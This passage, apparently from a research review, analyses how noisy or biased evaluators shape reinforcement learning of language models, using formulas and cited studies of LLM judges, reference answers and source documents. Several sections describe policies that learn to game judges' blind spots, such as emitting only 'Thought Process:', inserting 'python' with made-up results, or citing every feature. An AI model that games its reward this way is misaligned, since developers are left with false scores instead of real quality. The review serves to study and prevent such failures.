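expected reward = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

If a judge passes correct outputs at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f), the policy can raise its expected reward only by raising p, the share of its outputs that are correct. For example, a judge that passes 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones is barely better than a coin toss. Training against it still pushes towards correct answers, because a policy that is right 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.46, while one that is right 90% of the time earns 0.58.

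Statisticians call t − f Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how it affects training that compares outputs within a group. On average, a correct output's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With η for the learning rate, this gives

growth of p = η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves, drifts or gets worse. The size of J affects only the speed. When 30% of outputs are correct, a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 trains the policy at 77% of the speed of a perfect evaluator, and the 60/40 judge trains it at 18%. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted scores. The model's accuracy on unseen problems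 rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Real evaluators often have a J well above zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives both error rates for two evaluators on the same set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If these errors were random, the two would train a policy at about 93% and 46% of full speed at the same starting point.

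Slower learning means a worse policy if the developer's budget runs out first. It can also mean a worse policy however long training lasts, if there is a penalty on distance from a reference copy. When the penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β, the policy that best balances reward against penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by

exp(pass rate ÷ β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong response to differences in pass rate. If errors are random, the odds of a correct output grow by a factor of exp(J ÷ β). With β = 0.05 and 30% correct at the start, a judge with J = 0.8 brings the policy to practically 100%, but a judge with J = 0.1 brings it only to 76%.

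A developer who knows t and f can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections. The basic idea is to replace each score r with (r − f) ÷ (t − f). For the 60/40 judge, a pass then counts as 3 and a fail as −2, so correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would under a perfect evaluator. However, the individual scores become much noisier. Group comparison would cancel the rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after the comparison. To estimate how often the evaluator rejects correct answers, Cai and colleagues have a small model recheck some of the rejected answers during training.

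Policies can tolerate considerable random error even without a correction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and reversed all the test results for each group of outputs with a fixed probability. Up to a probability of 20%, the average score on validation problems stayed within 1 point of the 89 points reached with no reversals. The interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The score was about 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially from 40%. Later papers cite this work for a tolerance of 15%, but Plesner and colleagues decline to set a general threshold.

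Reversing a whole group is mild noise, because even at a rate of 20%, four in five updates still point in exactly the right direction. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual outputs, which scrambles the ranking within a group, a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. Models also differ in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which, with 40% of questions reversed, one model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise, while another model collapsed at 30%.

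Plesner and colleagues generated all their artificial noise with new random errors each time the policy was given a question, so there was no consistent error for it to exploit. A small language-model judge did far more harm than 30% noise. The judge's scores kept rising while performance on the real tests fell.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula for random errors assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that a judge has one blind spot. Of the policy's outputs, 30% are correct and pass 90% of the time, 69.9% are wrong in ordinary ways and pass 10% of the time, and 0.1% are wrong in a particular way that the judge always passes. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 99.9%, or 89.91%, compared with 90% without the blind spot.

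Flawed outputs start out 1/300 as common as correct ones. Reweighting by exp(pass rate ÷ β) multiplies this ratio by exp(0.1 ÷ β). At β = 0.05 the factor is 7.4, which makes flawed outputs about 2.5% as common as correct ones. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000, which makes them about 73 times as common.

| Penalty weight β | Correct | Wrong in ordinary ways | Flawed | Average pass rate | Judge's accuracy |
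|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 34% | 90% |
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 0.2% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | Almost none | 2.4% | 90% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | Almost none | 98.7% | 99.9% | 1% |

As the penalty weakens, the pass rate keeps rising, but the share of correct outputs rises to 99% and then falls to about 1%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall with their gold reward model. Correct and flawed outputs are equally common when β is about 0.018.

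A developer who never sets β that low may still get the bad result, because the reweighting starts again from the new mixture each time the latest policy replaces the reference copy. In DeepSeek's training, this happened every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum each time, five rounds at β = 0.05 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.01.

A reference answer can stop flawed outputs from taking over without making the judge perfect, because they take over only when they pass more often than correct ones. Suppose comparing outputs with the reference lowers the pass rate of flawed ones from 100% to 89%, while correct ones still pass 90% of the time. Training then lowers the ratio of flawed to correct outputs at every β, and at β = 0.01 it falls from 1:300 to about 1:800. Lowering the flawed outputs' pass rate only to 95% would not be enough, since they would become half as common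 as correct ones at β = 0.01 and would take over under a weaker penalty. The reference also must not make the judge reject more correct answers, for example because they are in an unexpected format, since flawed outputs could then take over with a lower pass rate.

More generally, as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the kind of output the evaluator passes most often. For long training under a weak penalty, the evaluator therefore has to pass correct outputs more often than any kind of wrong output the policy can reach, a requirement that has little to do with overall accuracy.

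Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this by training models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty evaluators. One evaluator rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. This slowed training, but one model switched to Chinese and kept learning. Another evaluator passed every output that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with correct scores. A third evaluator accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one. Versions that accepted wrong answers in this range only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer errors at the start than the original but trained worse policies, apparently because they pushed the policies to overestimate or underestimate.

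One of their findings seems to conflict with the worked example. Phrases that were rare at the start and went with wrong answers usually became rarer during training instead of taking over. This is probably because correct answers always passed in their experiment, so wrong answers with a trigger phrase could score as high as correct ones but no higher. In the worked example, correct answers fail 10% of the time, so flawed outputs can score higher on average. The formula also treats each kind of output separately, whereas an update that discourages ordinary wrong answers may discourage similar flawed ones too. It also gives only the best balance of reward and penalty, which training may never reach. Still, a run like DeepSeek's, with 512 answers per step, would produce a flawed output about once every two steps from the beginning.

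Policies find blind spots that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept anything that opened like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another experiment they cover, 5 out of 10 runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, so chance plays a part. Other mistakes can be harmless. In one study, incomplete tests for Python programs let wrong programs through and so raised the training reward, but performance on new problems didn't suffer, and the policy didn't learn to exploit the gaps over 800 steps.

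Accuracy is still a rough guide to whether a judge will improve the policy. In one comparison in the survey, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, while judges with at least 92% improved it. The judge in the worked example has an accuracy between these figures, and whether it helps or harms the policy depends on β.

Occasionally using a better evaluator can also help. Suppose a perfect evaluator replaces the flawed judge on one step in ten and the rewards average out. Flawed outputs then pass 90% of the time and correct ones 91%, a gap just large enough to stop the takeover. Egashira and colleagues found that one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm in their milder cases. But with the "python" trigger, they had to use the correct evaluator on every second step to prevent a collapse.

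### Measuring an evaluator's errors before training

Finding a blind spot in advance requires knowing the true quality of the outputs, which is usually impossible. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that quality exactly. The policy receives a request, a set of access rules and the decision to allow or block the request, and must explain the decision. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and whether the request includes personal data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees a decision.

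A good explanation cites the features that matter and no others. Its score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a smallest sufficient set that it cites:

true quality = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

with small deductions for excessive length or a misstated decision. If three features matter and the policy cites them along with five irrelevant ones, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the score is 0.55.

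Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this exact evaluator in seven ways. To measure how each version differed from the original, they recorded its selection error and the sign of its average error. Selection error is the probability that an evaluator prefers the worse of two outputs of different true quality, with ties counting as half, so a coin toss scores 0.5. An evaluator is optimistic if it scores outputs above their true quality on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. These measurements use a set of prepared explanations, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and don't require a policy.

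The first set of measurements was taken before any training. The table below uses a second set, which covers all seven evaluators but was taken after the first round of training. The sufficiency evaluator's selection error was almost the same in both sets, at 0.208 and 0.209, but the recall-only evaluator's rose from 0.132 to 0.193, and that of the evaluator with 15% noise rose from 0.143 to 0.192. Each policy had 4 billion parameters, started with a true quality of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. Where the table gives two final figures, they come from two runs.

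| Evaluator | What is wrong with it | Selection error | Average error | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features are enough, ignores extra ones | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Checks for missing features, ignores extra ones | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
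| Noise | Misreads whether the text cites a feature, 15% of the time | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell certain related features apart | 0.036 | Slightly optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Relies on a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

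In the first sufficiency run, the evaluator's score on unseen cases reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite nearly everything, which always includes enough to settle the decision. Its explanations did not get longer, so a word-count check would not have detected this. With the outcome-only evaluator, every output stated the right decision and got the same score, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

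Errors that barely changed the ranking did little harm, even when the scores were quite inaccurate. With one rule missing, the evaluator scored explanations far below their true quality, but the policies trained on its scores were about as good as those trained on exact scores.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the damage, meaning the true quality lost compared with exact training, as roughly

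damage = k × selection error × share of steps with any signal

with k = 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. But a lower k doesn't make a pessimistic evaluator safe. The noisy evaluator did about as much damage as the sufficiency one, because it distorted every step, while padding soon earned full marks and left many steps without a signal.

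Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰), whereas Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups 15% of the time and left the other 85% of groups untouched. The damage from 15% feature noise therefore need not contradict their results.

The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program and varied the model and settings. The sufficiency evaluator did damage in all ten new runs, and clearly more than chance would explain in seven, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. Optimistic errors again did more harm for a given selection error, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, but the new figure's uncertainty interval is 1.0 to 10.5. Neither the size of the trainable part of the network nor the numerical precision explained the smaller damage. The policy's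 starting ability mattered in one comparison. A weak model lost almost nothing, while the same model with better initial training lost 0.09, perhaps because it could now exploit the evaluator.

The measurements caught the padding problem because the prepared explanations included padded ones. On a random sample of the policy's early outputs, the same method can easily miss a blind spot. In the worked example, the judge's selection error would be 10.1% with the flawed outputs and 10.0% without them. The sign of the error can also mislead. If that judge passed only 80% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, it would be pessimistic on average, but it would favor the flawed outputs over the correct ones by an even larger margin. To find the flaw before the policy learns to exploit it, somebody has to think of it and include examples in the test.

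## Judging tests: the judge's own skill and the reference answer

Many studies test judges without training a policy. Researchers collect answers, ask experts to grade them and count how often a judge agrees with them. Such a test can't show what a policy would learn to exploit, but it lets researchers change one of an evaluator's advantages and hold the others fixed. The table in the earlier accounting example didn't show whether a small judge with an expert's answer would beat a much larger judge without one. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this comparison in *No Free Labels*.

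### Judges with and without an expert's answer

Nine financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years for $21,000 in total and pays $3,000 of it at the start. What should its accounts show after nine months? The reference answer spreads the cost evenly, for an expense of $7,875, and records the unpaid $4,875 as owed. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations.

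Six models answered all 200 questions. The smallest had 2 billion parameters and the strongest was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers and failed any answer with a mistaken step. The study then dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict.

Five of the models also served as judges. Each judge saw either no reference, its own answer, or the human reference. In one task, it marked single answers right or wrong. In the other, it chose between a right answer and a wrong one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

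The simple rate of agreement with the experts would be misleading here, because guessing also produces some agreement. If the experts pass 60% of answers and a judge passes 70% at random, they agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge in this example agreed with the experts on 77% of answers, its κ would be 1 − 0.23 ÷ 0.46 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. When exactly half the answers are right, κ equals J, the difference in pass rates that determines how fast a policy learns when errors are random.

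The table shows κ for choosing between two answers. The first figure in each cell is for questions the judge had answered correctly itself, and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78, 0.30 | 0.86, 0.16 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.79, 0.39 | 0.86, 0.35 | 0.93, 0.92 |
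| Yi 1.5, 34 billion | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.02 | 0.77, 0.56 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.67, −0.08 | 0.88, −0.08 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.78, 0.63 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, its κ was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. Ignoring ties, these values correspond to choosing correctly in 93% and 58% of pairs. The human reference raised κ on the questions it couldn't answer to 0.83. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but the human reference closed most of the gap, so the main problem must have been that GPT-4o didn't know the answer.

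The small judge with the human reference beat the large one without it. When marking single answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a κ of 0.63 with the reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answer as the reference. Yet Qwen had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, and some of the answers it graded were GPT-4o's. Qwen's lead was much smaller when choosing between two answers, where it scored 0.85 on F1, another measure of accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 0.82. When both judges had the human reference, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with a κ of 0.68 for single answers.

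Even a program with no understanding can make some use of a reference. METEOR, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, had a κ of 0.28 on the pairs. Five leading reward models, which saw no reference, scored between 0.24 and 0.44.

These results probably make the human reference look somewhat better than it is. The graders saw the same reference and were told to grade as if it were correct. So κ partly measures whether two readers of the same text agree, and a mistake in the text wouldn't lower it. The references contain at least small mistakes. For example, one published reference gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%.

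### Does a judge have to know the answer?

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge is trustworthy only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on the first condition. It tested 11 models as judges on 21 tasks and at first also found that models judged better on questions they could answer. On a broad set of exam questions, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% on questions it could answer and 35% on the rest.

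But a gap like this can appear even if the judge passes every answer, so that its verdicts carry no information. The questions a judge can answer tend to be easier for other models too. Suppose those models get 90% of these questions right and only 40% of the others. The judge's verdicts are then 90% accurate on the first group and 40% accurate on the second. The judges in the study also leaned toward passing answers, and on average they passed 11 to 22 percentage points more than were correct.

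To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let G be whether the judge's own answer is right, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer it judged is right. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

partial correlation of G and J = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) ÷ √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

The association between answering and judging, after accounting for the correctness of the judged answer, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 model-dataset combinations and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues infer that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

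Knowing the answer to a question helps a judge a great deal, even if the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly looks small. Suppose a judge can answer half the questions and gives the right verdict 70% of the time. An ordinary correlation of 0.28 would then mean about 83% correct verdicts on the questions it can answer and 57% on the others. *No Free Labels* found a large difference even though its judges gained nothing by being lenient, since each pair contained one right and one wrong answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on those it could not. But a model's exam score is a poor basis for choosing it as a judge, because a knowledgeable model can still be too lenient.

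The link grew stronger when the judge had to compare each answer with its own, with the partial correlation rising by about 0.35 on average. On the exam questions, this comparison improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. A weaker judge is likely to mark correct answers wrong because they don't match its own wrong answers.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) also reports leniency as its main finding. Judges tested in three languages tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human grades showed that the changes were generally right. The direction of the error matters for training because a lenient judge is an optimistic evaluator, and in the access-control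 experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, optimistic evaluators did more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error.

In *No Free Labels*, judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference answer or used their own, and a human-written reference reduced it. This is a reason to be cautious about using a copy of the policy as its judge.

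### Wrong, incomplete and disbelieved references

Reference answers are often wrong. GPT-4 wrote the ones that came with MT-Bench, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them, 15 (37.5%) had a wrong answer or a right answer with invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference gives 0 because of a dropped minus sign, so a judge that trusted it would mark every correct answer wrong.

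The study measured this harm by giving judges human references with an added error that changed the final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average κ across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference from an unrelated question did no harm (κ of 0.50), so judges seem able to disregard obviously irrelevant text but not subtle errors. Who wrote the reference mattered less. GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct gave a κ of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. A developer might therefore save money by having a model write the references and paying experts only to check them.

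A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers to open-ended questions. When the judge compared them with references, it passed only 5 wrong answers but failed 66 right ones, mostly because the references didn't include every acceptable answer. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The judge needed independent facts to settle the mismatches. In training, failing so many right answers would make it easier for flawed ones to dominate.

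Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference answer helps a judge when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. On one set of 500 pairs, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because the correct answers simply repeated the reference. When the task was to find errors in summaries, a reference summary seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was within chance under one of two scoring methods.

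Even a correct and complete reference doesn't help if the judge disregards it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced the true references for factual questions with false ones, using either a plausible alternative or a random answer of the same type. For example, they replaced the name of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with that of another goalkeeper or of someone who had never played football. The judge then graded two answers, and was supposed to pass the one that matched the false reference and fail the true one.

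On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded answers correctly 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% of the time with random replacements. A judge would score 50% with a false reference if it rejected both the true answer, for contradicting the reference, and the answer that matched the reference, for being untrue. The judges had the most trouble with answers that matched the false reference. When the replacement was the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy barely dropped, so the judges could grade by the reference as long as they agreed with it.

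Larger judges weren't reliably better, but newer and more deliberate ones did much better. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. On the science questions, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 49 points when it answered at once, while the version that reasoned first lost 14. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

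These replacements were false and often absurd, so the test measures obedience more than how judges treat good references. Plausible replacements caused smaller losses, at most 22 points for GPT-4o. In *No Free Labels*, the same model also made good use of human references on questions it had got wrong, where the reference must often have contradicted its own judgment. Obedience can also lead to wrong grades. When one altered reference confused annuities with retirement accounts, GPT-4o noticed the mistake and passed a correct answer that a perfectly obedient judge would have failed, although its prompt said that the reference was always correct.

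### Judges too weak to use a reference

Comparing an answer with a reference takes some skill, and very small models may not have enough. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges. The judges chose the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. In one condition, they also saw a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model.

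| Judge | Reasoning questions: alone | With reference | Thinking first, no reference | Hard chat questions: alone | With reference | Thinking first, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% | 46.6% | 49.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |

The reference answer raised the two larger judges' scores on the reasoning questions by almost 9 points but did not raise the smallest judge's. On easy chat questions, it lowered the smallest judge's score from 64.0% to 57.1%. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the reference contained almost no usable information for that judge.

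Thinking before the verdict helped the judge more than a reference answer did on both kinds of question. For the 4-billion-parameter judge on reasoning questions, thinking took 2.45 times the computation of an immediate verdict, while adding the reference took 1.55 times. The reference came from another model and was not checked. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test thinking and a reference together, so a judge with both might do better still.

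The minimum depends on the task and the model, and can't be given as a number of parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge was useless on hard chat questions but well above chance on reasoning questions when it generated a chain of thought first. Krumdick and colleagues, however, couldn't use their 2-billion-parameter model as a judge because it didn't reliably produce a verdict in the required format.

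### Grading solutions that the judge cannot produce

An evaluator can sometimes grade a problem it can't solve. For example, a program can check a factorization it couldn't find, because a correct one is easy to recognize. Research mathematics is a harder test of this ability, since a solution may be long, the mistake subtle and the answer unknown.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose a way to grade such solutions indirectly. They put a candidate solution in a model's prompt as an example and ask the model to solve related questions whose answers are known. If a solution contains the right method, it should help with these questions more than a wrong solution would. Its score, which they call consequence-based utility, is

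U = correct attempts at the related questions ÷ all attempts

If the model solves the related questions in 40 of 64 attempts after reading one solution and in 20 of 64 after reading another, the solutions score 0.63 and 0.31, and the first is more likely to be correct. The model never has to judge whether either solution is right.

One of the study's example questions asks for a number connected with a symmetry structure called D8. A correct solution shows that the number equals the count of certain subsets, called left cells, and gives 11,504. A wrong solution starts the same way but confuses the left cells with a different set of objects and gives 170. One of the related questions asks for the same number for another structure, E7. A model that copied the confusion would get E7 wrong too, which a program could detect by comparing the model's answer with the known one.

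The researchers collected 70 original problems from mathematics faculty, with up to two related questions each. More than half of the originals were too hard for every model they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each original, they gathered four correct and five incorrect solutions from models, plus one from the person who wrote the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then graded the solutions both as an ordinary judge and by consequences, with 64 runs per solution for each method.

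As an ordinary judge, the model ranked a correct solution first 67.2% of the time, and the indirect method raised this to 76.3%. Its chance of ranking a random correct solution above a random wrong one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%, so its selection error fell from about 0.29 to 0.20. The ordinary judge scored the human mathematicians' solution above the average wrong one on only 48.6% of problems, probably because experts write tersely. The indirect method did so on 82.9%.

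Both methods gave correct solutions higher average scores than wrong ones, even on problems the model almost never solved. The ordinary judge's margin shrank sharply as the problems got harder, but the indirect method's did not. So the saying is false as a strict rule, though it describes a real weakness of judges that only read a solution and decide whether it looks right. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the ordinary judge had rated above average and the indirect method had rated below average. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check or reuse the argument.

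The indirect method still needs reference answers, though to different questions. Each problem package, with its related questions and solutions, cost about $600. When the researchers used models to write related questions for problems from mathematics papers, the method still beat the judge by a wide margin. But the correct answers in that test came from agreement among models, which is weaker evidence. The related questions also have to be the right difficulty. If the model can solve them without help, it can do well even when given a wrong solution, so its scores are a poor measure of whether the solution is correct. On an easier set of competition problems, the ordinary judge ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the indirect method.

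Son and colleagues ranked fixed solutions and did not train a policy on the scores. A policy trained on them might learn to write solutions that show the general method well but get the original question wrong. A solution with a sound argument but an arithmetic slip in the last line should help with the related questions almost as much as a perfect one.

### Research proposals

Some tasks have neither a reference answer nor a related question with a known answer. The quality of a research proposal, for example, may become clear only after years of work, if ever. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

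Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Among the revised judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement was 68%.

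The final test keeps 92 pairs in which one such researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter measure, which counts only people who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs. The experts therefore appear skilled partly because the test keeps cases on which they were likely to agree.

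The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and all were within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of agents. So by August 2026, models' large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, hadn't carried over to this test.

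With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If all nineteen models that took the test had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it thought longer, and rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, when it thought longer while scoring proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in that comparison improved in both formats.

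Part of the problem was a consistent bias. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of those 18. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but such pairs matter most for training, because group comparison sets a policy's outputs against other outputs for the same question.

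A low score doesn't prove that a model has bad judgment, because the labels are opinions and the model could be right where the researchers are wrong. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time and better tools might bring the models closer to the experts, or change what the experts prefer. Until some of the proposed research has been done, a developer who trains a policy on a model's verdicts has little besides agreement among experts to check them against.

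## Judging tests: source documents and tools

Many outputs can't be judged on their own but are easy to judge beside a document or a program's results. One example is the answer discussed earlier, that the retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only this answer and asked whether it contained an error. In three separate runs, the judge found none. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

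### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on seven public datasets, changing only the material given to the judge. In one test, three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the measure the researchers report, averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. A judge that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however common the faults are. The best of the three judges scored 0.587 without the documents, while the worst scored 0.775 with them.

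J, the difference in pass rates, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the documents raised its balanced accuracy from 0.575 to 0.795, and therefore J from 0.15 to 0.59. If the errors were random and half of the policy's outputs were correct, the policy would learn about four times as fast with the documents.

We would expect this pattern from the data-processing inequality, but three judges are too few to prove that every judge without the source is limited to about 0.59. Still, examining the answer alone more closely didn't help. Most of the answers contradicted their source but were internally consistent, and when the researchers added a detector for contradictions within each answer, the share of errors that the judge found fell from 65% to 30%.

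The source didn't always help this much. It raised balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points on dialogues and 1.1 points on summaries of long documents, where the judge apparently couldn't use so much text. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 points when it was shown the English sentence.

### How much of the source, and what to put beside it

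A judge doesn't need the whole source. When Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full text. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest nearly tripled the false alarms. The easiest improvement was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for every error it reported, which reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point.

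The evaluator needs the right source document. In a related test, giving it a document of similar length from another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while giving it the true source lowered them to 7.5. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the true source was also included. Adding up to ten of them lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points.

The earlier result on summaries suggested that a correct reference can hinder the judge when it is one of many acceptable answers. The researchers varied whether the judge saw the news article, a human-written reference summary, or both.

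| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

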